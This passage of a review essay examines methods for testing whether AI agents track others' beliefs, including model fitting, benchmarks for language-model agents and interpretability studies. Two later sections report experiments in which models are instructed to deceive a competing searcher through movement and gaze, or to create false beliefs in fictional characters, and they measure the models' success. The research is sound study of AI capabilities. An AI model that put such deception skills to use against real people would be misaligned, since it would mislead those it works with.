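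The researchers could have tested something close to it. They separately described each animal's play by how far it copied the hider's past moves and repeated its own. They also note that a weighted sum of both players' past moves can imitate their recursive players with up to about 80 per cent accuracy. Adding that weighted sum as an eleventh candidate model would have shown whether explaining the animals' choices required anything more.

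### Simulated players of known type

A comparison can also pick the wrong model when the right one is among the candidates. Two models may make nearly the same predictions for the histories that occur, or there may be too few choices to separate them. Researchers check for this by simulating choices from each candidate, fitting all the candidates to those choices, and counting how often the comparison picks the model that generated them.

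Suppose the comparison correctly labels 90 of 100 simulated belief trackers, but also labels 30 of 100 simulated reward learners as belief trackers. A real group consisting only of reward learners would then appear to contain 30 per cent belief trackers. If the comparison labels 48 per cent of a real group as belief trackers, the true share $x$ satisfies

$$0.9x + 0.3(1 - x) = 0.48,$$

which gives $x = 0.3$. Without the simulation, a researcher would overestimate the share by more than half.

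*Reading wild minds* reports a check of this kind, called a confusion analysis, and concludes that the experiment could distinguish the ten candidates well. This makes it less likely that the fitting procedure misclassified reward learning as influence learning. The analysis can't rule out the repeating habit, because it included no simulated players with that habit.

In a related check, parameter recovery, researchers simulate players from a single model with known parameter values and test whether fitting the model to the simulated choices returns those values. The check assumes the model is right, so it can show only whether the estimates are trustworthy under that assumption.

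### Inferring beliefs and desires from movement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed a related method called Bayesian theory of mind. Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, describe its central assumption, which is that agents choose actions to satisfy their preferences given what they know. An observer can then use Bayes' rule to work backwards from a movement to the belief $b$ and desire $g$ that probably produced it:

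$$P(b, g \mid \text{movement}) \propto P(\text{movement} \mid b, g)\,P(b, g).$$

In the two-box scene, suppose box A also contains a lamp, and the observer knows the partner wants either the key or the lamp. The partner walks to box A, opens it, leaves the lamp and goes to box B. The observer starts with the probabilities in the second column and assumes that the partner usually heads for the box where it expects to find what it wants.

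| Partner's desire and belief | At the start | After it walks to A | After it leaves the lamp and goes to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants the key, thinks it is in A | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| wants the key, thinks it is in B | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| wants the lamp | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

In the calculation, the partner walks to A with probability 0.9 if it expects to find what it wants there, and 0.1 otherwise. It later moves to B with probability 0.9 if it wants the key, and 0.05 if it wants the lamp. The walk to A could mean either that the partner has a false belief about the key or that it simply wants the lamp. The move to B makes the false belief much more likely.

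Baker and colleagues used the method mainly to explain how people infer what others want and know. If researchers apply it to an artificial agent, it always returns some belief and desire, because it assumes that the agent has them. It also infers the agent's own beliefs, so to test whether the agent tracks its partner's beliefs, researchers would need to compare a model of an agent that infers those beliefs with models of agents that don't.

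Lim and colleagues built agents of both kinds for a cooking game. One kind uses Bayes' rule to infer which task its partner has chosen, and gives up that task if the partner is better placed to do it. Teams of a person and one of these agents averaged about 122 points more than teams of a person and an agent without the inference. But Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule, leaving a task to a partner that wants it and is closer to it, also explains the agent's decisions. If a comparison omitted such a rule, Bayesian inference could appear to be the only good explanation of the agent's choices. The agent also infers only its partner's current task, so even a decisive result would be about tracking goals rather than beliefs.

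### Fitting the models to language-model agents

Recent applications to artificial agents mostly concern language models. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded the choices of 251 people and 2,099 language-model agents in two games. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Each participant played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm. An extra prompt asked some of the language-model agents to predict the employer's choice before choosing.

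The candidates included reward learning, fictitious play and "influence play", which adds a correction for what the employer expects of the employee. The researchers then simulated new games from each winning model to see whether it reproduced the original behaviour. These are some of the results:

| Player | Best-fitting model | Rounds spent working, actual / simulated | Rounds with a change of choice, actual / simulated |
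|---|---|---|---|
| People | influence play | 34% / 35% | 46% / 48% |
| DeepSeek | reward learning | 1% / 66% | 0% / 7% |
| DeepSeek, extra prompt | fictitious play | 40% / 34% | 39% / 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | reward learning | 5% / 59% | 4% / 9% |
| GPT-4.1, extra prompt | influence play | 47% / 44% | 70% / 69% |
| GPT-5 | influence play | 34% / 32% | 53% / 43% |

Without the extra prompt, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked almost every time. Reward learning fit both best in the comparison of likelihoods, but simulated reward learners did not reproduce the shirking and worked in most rounds. During fitting, each prediction is based on the agent's real history, so the model can predict more shirking after a long run of shirking. In a simulation, each choice is based only on earlier simulated choices, and the simulation drifts towards working.

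The extra prompt shifted the fits for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 towards models that track the opponent. This is partly expected, since the prompt requires them to predict the opponent's choice. GPT-5's result is more informative because it had no such prompt, although simulated influence players changed their choice less often than GPT-5 did.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against algorithms that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and it was the only group that did better as its opponents became more sophisticated. However, the language models could see a written record of the last ten rounds, while people had to rely on memory. ToMk, a model that reasons recursively about the opponent, best fit GPT-5's choices. CHASE, another recursive model, best fit the choices of people and of DeepSeek without the extra prompt.

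CHASE fitted GPT-5's choices about as well as ToMk did, but it lost the comparison because it has five parameters to ToMk's three and extra parameters are penalised. Sohail and colleagues report good to excellent parameter recovery for the winning models. That supports the parameter estimates, but it doesn't show how often the comparison would select ToMk when CHASE, or a rule not among the candidates, had generated the choices.

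The model that best fit DeepSeek's choices without the extra prompt also differed between the games. It was reward learning in the inspection game and a recursive model in rock-paper-scissors. The prompt changed the best fit to fictitious play in both games, which is a higher level than reward learning but a lower one than the recursive model. A fitted level therefore seems to describe how an agent plays a particular game rather than a fixed capacity of the agent.

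Teo raises a further doubt about estimates from single choices. In a well-known game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player chooses about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. A language model could recall such an answer without reasoning about the other players. Teo also had Qwen 2.5 models play a ten-round game in which players contribute to a shared fund. People's contributions typically decline over the rounds, but the models' stayed flat or rose. Teo concludes that these models pick a level according to the type of game and don't revise it during play.

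Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, point out that a model that fits a language model's choices may not describe how the language model makes them. Instead of relying on fitted models, they had language models play a two-choice version of hide-and-seek against recursive algorithms of known type, whose beliefs the researchers could read at every step. When GPT-5.4 had to report what its opponent expected it to do, its mean squared error was 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have scored by always answering 50 per cent. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 67 per cent of the time when it relied on its own estimate of that belief and 96 per cent when the researchers supplied the true one, so it was evidently much better at using the belief than at inferring it. Sohail and colleagues studied a different model and game, so these results don't refute their recursive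 account of GPT-5. They do show that researchers should test an agent's estimates of its opponent's beliefs directly, rather than infer them from a good fit.

### Searching for models instead of listing them

A computer can search for models missing from the researchers' list. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score. The score rewarded programs that predicted a player's choices in rock-paper-scissors and were easy for a person to understand. The data came from 411 people and several language models, each playing games of 300 rounds against simple automated opponents.

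The best simple programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both learned from reward and modelled the opponent, but Gemini's opponent model was more sophisticated. Wang and colleagues caution that these programs may not match the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. The search may also favour opponent modelling, because the language model that writes the programs can draw on published theories of strategic behaviour, many of which include it.

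Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, tested how well such a search can recover a known answer. They hid 75 game-playing programs and asked twelve language models to reconstruct each one from its behaviour. The language models could watch a program play and write new opponents to provoke revealing moves. The researchers measured how far each reconstruction's actions differed from the hidden program's. On average, the reconstructions closed between 34 and 72 per cent of the initial gap, depending on the language model. No model closed the gap almost completely for more than 7 of the 75 programs. Designing opponents mainly helped the stronger models.

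Nobody seems to have run a full comparison of this kind, with recovery checks, on agents trained only by reward. The recurrent network that Ostrow, Yang and Seo trained to play matching pennies would be a good subject, because the game has the same structure as the hiding game. Researchers could pair the network with level-1 opponents, which form expectations about its next choice, and fit the candidate models to its play. If a level-2 model fit best, they could look in the network's hidden state for that model's running estimate of what the opponent expects. They could then alter the estimate and check whether the network's next choice changed as the model predicts.

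## Language-model agents: predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

Researchers have to infer what a recurrent network expects of its opponent from its choices or its hidden state. With a language model, they can also ask what it expects. For example, an experimenter could put the model in the two-box scene, pause the episode as the partner returns, and ask where the partner will look for the key. The model would then choose whether to fetch the key or wait at the door.

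A model's prediction about its partner and its own choice of action are separate pieces of evidence. If the model answers "box A" and then waits at the door, it has predicted its partner correctly but hasn't acted on the prediction. If it fetches the key after wrongly answering "box B", it has made the right choice, but its answer doesn't explain that choice.

### Scoring predictions and choices separately

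Riemer and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind, define one measure for each. The first is a loss, which is larger the worse an agent predicts its partner. If $a^2_1, \dots, a^2_T$ are the partner's actions over $T$ steps and $\hat a^2_1, \dots, \hat a^2_T$ are the predicted ones, the literal loss is

$$L = D\big(\phi(a^2_1, \dots, a^2_T),\ \phi(\hat a^2_1, \dots, \hat a^2_T)\big).$$

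Here $\phi$ summarises a series of actions and $D$ measures how far apart two summaries are. In the simplest case, $\phi$ leaves the actions unchanged and $D$ is the percentage of wrong predictions. $\phi$ can also represent something that underlies the actions, such as an intention or a belief.

The functional measure is regret, the reward an agent misses by not playing the best response to its partner:

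$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r^*_t - r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's reward at step $t$ and $r^*_t$ is what the best response would have earned.

Riemer and colleagues applied both measures to rock-paper-scissors, using open models that are now several generations old. Each model played 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so random play has a regret of 1 point per round.

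| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| LLAMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |

The third column follows from the second. The best reply to a wrong prediction either draws or loses, so each wrong prediction forfeits 1.5 points on average. LLAMA-2 70B Chat mispredicted 7.9 per cent of moves, so it would have forfeited $0.079 \times 1.5 \approx 0.119$ points per round if it had played the best reply to each prediction. But it forfeited 0.857, which is little better than choosing at random.

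The researchers used separate prompts to get predictions and moves, so a model didn't have to use its prediction when choosing a move. They argue that people can be expected to act on their predictions, but that this has to be tested for language models. Later models do better at the game, as GPT-5 did in Sohail and colleagues' study.

The test also provides limited evidence about beliefs. An opponent that always plays rock has no beliefs that matter, and predicting it requires only a count of its past moves. The table-based learner had by far the lowest regret, yet it stored only how well each move had worked after each combination of moves in the previous round. Low regret is therefore not evidence of belief tracking, though high regret combined with good predictions does show that an agent isn't acting on its predictions.

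### Household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 tasks in a simulated 3D house in which it matters what an agent's partners know. Nearly all the tasks are for two or three agents. Each agent can enter only certain rooms, starts with some private facts and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs on when only its partner can put it there. In half the tasks, agents also have private goals.

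A run succeeds if everything in the house ends up in the required state. Afterwards, the experimenter asks each agent what another agent knows, such as what state a partner thinks the fridge is in. Each of seven models attempted every task three times. On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three runs, although the models averaged 45 per cent on the belief questions.

Those two figures come from different scoring rules. The 45 per cent is an average over single runs. Under the stricter rule, which requires success in all three runs, the models averaged about 16 per cent on the belief questions. The table gives single-run averages for the four models with complete results and for all seven models.

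| Model | Standard set: task completed | Standard set: belief questions | Hard set: task completed | Hard set: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39% | 28% | 7% | 63% |
| Gemini-Flash | 43% | 28% | 4% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 18% | 3% | 44% |
| o3 | 13% | 34% | 5% | 53% |
| Mean of all seven | 19% | 19% | 5% | 45% |

The gap appears only on the hard set, partly because models scored much higher on the belief questions there. On the standard set there was no gap on average, and both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering the belief questions. How Juneja and colleagues produced the tasks may also have contributed to the gap. A coding agent wrote them using earlier tasks as examples, and current models had failed 90 per cent of those examples for the hard set and 80 per cent for the standard set. Choosing examples this way tends to lower the completion rate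 but not the scores on the belief questions.

The timing of the questions also matters. An agent questioned at the end may answer correctly because it learned what its partner knows in the last few steps, after it had to decide whom to message. Asking just before each decision would give a fairer comparison, but the question itself might change what the agent does.

Juneja and colleagues first ran every task with all private facts revealed to every agent, and discarded any task that the agents still couldn't complete. Weak planning and trouble with the controls, such as clumsy navigation, are therefore unlikely to explain the failures. They also examined 40 failures by hand and classed 37 as breakdowns in coordinating knowledge. In one, an agent sent a message identifying the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one.

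But that description fits two different faults. The agent may not have registered that its partners lacked the fact, or it may have registered this and planned its messages badly. *ToMAS* (2026), which builds tests from real failures of multi-agent systems, similarly notes that some apparent misalignments between agents may be problems of protocol, tool use or design that don't involve a partner's beliefs.

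One way to separate the two faults would be to give each agent a correct, continually updated list of what its partners know, as Sclar and colleagues did for their oracle. If the agents still failed, the fault would be in their planning. Xie and colleagues did something similar in their hiding game, where GPT-5.4 chose well once it was given its opponent's true belief. But that game only requires choosing between two options, while an agent in the house has to ration its messages and pass facts through partners who can't all reach one another.

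### Helping and misleading through movement and gaze

An agent can also inform or deceive a partner without words. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, put two agents in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which held a reward. The informed agent knew which box held it, and the searcher had to work it out. Over ten rounds both agents could move, turn and change their facial expressions, and in every third round they also talked. The box that opened at the end was the one the searcher had come closest to. In cooperative trials the informed agent shared in the searcher's success, and in competitive trials it gained when the searcher got the wrong box.

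The instructions also set how far the informed agent should reason. At the lower level, it acts on its own preferences, so it should approach the reward even in a competitive trial, revealing the reward's location. At the higher level, it should consider what the searcher will infer, and mislead the searcher when they compete. Yan and colleagues found that changing this instruction did not reliably affect the vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in the intended way.

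The informed agent's movement and gaze were each scored from −1 (consistently towards the empty box) to 1 (consistently towards the reward). Among the eleven vision-language models, internvl-14b signalled most clearly, especially in cooperative trials. The smaller qwenvl-4b also signalled clearly to some extent. In the two competitive conditions, its movement scored 0.82 and 0.72 and its gaze 0.40 and 0.54. These positive scores mean that it moved and looked mainly towards the reward even when its instructions called for deception.

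Reading the signals was harder than sending them. With both of these models, the searcher's choice was almost unrelated to what the informed agent had done. No vision-language model both signalled clearly and read signals well.

The only system that did both was PCM-LLM, which combines a language model with a hand-built module for representing other agents' beliefs. On a scale from −1 to 1, its searcher followed the signals at 0.90 in the competitive condition without deception and at −0.44 in the condition with deception, which means it tended to go against them. Yan and colleagues interpret this as successful deception, but it is an odd kind, because the informed agent still moved and looked mostly towards the reward. The searcher may have distrusted honest signals or relied on what the informed agent told it.

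Despite its title, the study doesn't separately score what the models can report about the searcher's beliefs. It therefore shows that the models fail to act well, but not that they hold a correct belief about their partner and fail to use it. Some of the failures also have more basic causes. Three of the models reached neither box in more than half of their trials. Another, internvl-8b, gave clearer signals in cooperative trials when the researchers replaced its view of the room with a blank image, so the original image had evidently been interfering with its performance. None of the vision-language models had more than 15 billion parameters, and the study didn't compare them with humans.

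In a further experiment, Yan and colleagues trained internvl-8b to imitate PCM-LLM's actions. In the deception condition, the share of trials with the intended outcome rose from about 0.4 to 0.7, but the two agents were not communicating better. Results in cooperative trials got worse, and the searcher tended to go against the informed agent's signals in every condition, including those where it should have followed them.

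### Creating a false belief on purpose

Results for stronger models are less one-sided. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce particular beliefs in fictional characters. For example, a model might have to make a character believe that an object is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. It could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, and characters saw whatever happened in the room they were in. Some goals concerned one character's belief about another's belief, and a model could have up to three goals at once.

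Each task had a matching question version, in which the model read a story where the goal had already been achieved and had to answer every question about the resulting beliefs and facts. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. Its last column gives the overlap expected if answering correctly and acting correctly were independent.

| Model | Answered correctly | Acted correctly | Did both | Expected to do both if unrelated |
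|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 338 | 350 | 276 | 269 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 355 | 209 | 183 | 169 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 356 | 160 | 134 | 129 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 148 | 132 | 124 |

Three of these models show the familiar gap between stating beliefs and acting on them, but GPT-5 acted about as well as it answered. It was also the only model to do better than the 40 people who attempted the tasks by dragging figures around a screen. The claim that language models in general can state beliefs but not act on them is therefore too broad. None of the studies described here tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the gap may have narrowed further.

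Sober's test for a shared state can be applied to the overlap between GPT-5's successes at answering and acting. If GPT-5 used a single representation of each character's belief for both, its successes should coincide more often than expected by chance. They coincided on only 7 more tasks than expected, and some of that excess could come from tasks that were easier in both versions. But errors unrelated to beliefs, such as losing track of one of three goals, would weaken the association, so the small excess doesn't prove that GPT-5 used two separate processes.

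Stories in its training text could also have contributed to GPT-5's success. A model that has read hundreds of versions of the Sally–Anne task could give a character a false belief about an object by following the plot, without working out what anyone would see. Success with combinations of several goals is harder to explain this way, and GPT-5 still completed 60 to 70 per cent of the false-belief tasks with three goals. But the models' results varied more than people's did when Slater and colleagues moved the same problems from, for example, a hotel to a wedding reception. This suggests that both the wording and the structure of a task influenced the models.

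In these tasks the model also receives the target belief as an instruction, whereas an agent in the two-box scene has to notice for itself that its partner has a false belief and that the belief matters. Slater and colleagues' characters obey every command and do nothing on their own, so the model never has to use a character's actions to revise its view of what that character believes.

### What a verbal answer adds

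An agent's answers to questions can distinguish explanations that predict the same action. An agent might fetch the key because it thinks its partner is misinformed, because it thinks the partner is ignorant, or because it has learned to fetch whenever a partner was away. An experimenter who relies on actions needs a new trial to separate each pair of explanations. Asking the agent where its partner will look first, and what the partner would say if asked where the key is, could separate them in one episode. Questions can also test for beliefs that don't affect the agent's current choice.

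A model's answer about its partner may come from a different process than its action. The question prompts the model to reason about the partner, which the task alone may not have done. The model can then work out an answer from the record of the episode, as an uninvolved reader could.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, compared these two situations. They had language-model agents conduct 160 negotiations over five issues, with each side's priorities hidden from the other. A model then read the transcripts and named one negotiator's top priority. It was right 51 per cent of the time in the role of the other negotiator and 54 per cent in the role of an outsider, a difference that was not significant. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The model therefore seems to have based its answers on the transcript, without any special benefit from having taken part.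 Li and colleagues caution that such reports may not match what drove the negotiators' moves.

The reader's answers also depended on its own interests. Its accuracy was 67 per cent when its private payoffs matched those of the negotiator it was judging, and 52 per cent when they were opposed. The transcript was identical in both cases, so the reader had partly attributed its own priorities to the negotiator. In a test where a model and its partner have similar priorities, this error would look like good partner modelling.

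The model was also tested on second-order belief: in the role of one negotiator, it had to say what the partner believed that negotiator's top priority was. Its answer matched the partner's reported belief 73 per cent of the time, although that belief was correct only 51 per cent of the time. But the same model answered for both sides, so it could have predicted the partner's report from what it would conclude given the same transcript.

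A model's verbal answers can also be inconsistent with one another. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models infer speakers' beliefs, intentions and other mental states from real conversations, and most were right at least 80 per cent of the time. They then gave the models only a list of a speaker's mental states and asked which of four continuations of the conversation fitted it. Most scored near or below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, although Gemini 3 Pro reached about 83 per cent. A model that can name a mental state may therefore be unable to use it, even to answer another multiple-choice question.

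A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that three models confidently gave wrong yes-or-no answers about the direction of causation, but answered almost perfectly when choosing between options labelled A and B. The same problem could arise when an experimenter asks a model "Does your partner know where the key is?", although the study didn't involve partners.

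### Finding and altering belief information inside a model

Researchers have also used interventions to find out what a language model's answers depend on. The model processes text in layers, each with a list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Components called attention heads carry information between positions in the text.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama-3-70B processes short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They found that the model labels characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. When asked what a character believes a container holds, the model first identifies whether the answer is the first or second drink, then retrieves the word for it.

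Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying the model's internal states from one story into another. Suppose the first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The second story mentions tea first, and the right answer is tea. When they copied the state at the end of the prompt from the second story into the first at a late layer (after layer 56 of the model's 80), the answer changed to tea in all 80 cases. When they copied it at layers 34 to 52 instead, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is what one would expect if the copied state meant "the drink mentioned first".

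In other versions, a sentence states whether one character can see what the other does. Replacing the model's internal states for a sentence saying the character can't see with those for a sentence saying the character can changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen. The model therefore represents who can see whom and uses this to answer questions about belief. However, characters in these stories who miss something are only unaware of it and never hold a false belief about it.

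In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the facts. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and then the owner moves the truck. The researchers compared such stories with two cases in which something without a mind is out of date. The first is a photograph taken before the truck moved, and the second is a variable in computer code that keeps an old value after the original has changed.

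Mostly the same heads mattered in all three. Sahin and colleagues then selected 22 heads that were important for false beliefs and pushed their outputs towards "out of date". They measured the effect in logits, the scores a model uses to calculate the probability of each possible next word. A shift of one logit between two answers multiplies the odds of one over the other by about 2.7.

| Source of the change | Shift towards the other answer on belief questions (logits) |
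|---|---|
| Belief stories | 20.9 |
| Photograph stories | 23.2 |
| Computer code | 15.6 |

These shifts were measured against random changes of the same size, and reversing the change reversed the effect. A change derived from photographs altered answers about beliefs at least as much as one derived from beliefs. In people, by contrast, one region of the brain responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues conclude that the model relies on a general mechanism for detecting outdated information, though they don't rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs.

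A general mechanism could still meet the three-part standard for belief tracking, which concerns how a state behaves and doesn't require that the state be used only to represent minds. It is unclear whether these heads respond to an outdated belief or only to a missed change, because each story contains just one change, and missing it always makes the belief outdated. If the owner moved the truck away and back again after Alice drove off, she would have missed two changes but her belief would still be correct. The same control reveals the missed-event rule in the two-box scene.

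Both studies changed a model's answers about characters in a story. To test whether its actions would change too, researchers could give the same model a text version of the two-box scene, alter the heads as the partner returns, and record where the model predicts the partner will look and whether the model fetches the key. If both changed, the prediction and the action would depend on the same information. If only the prediction changed, the model's statements about its partner would be a poor guide to why it acts.
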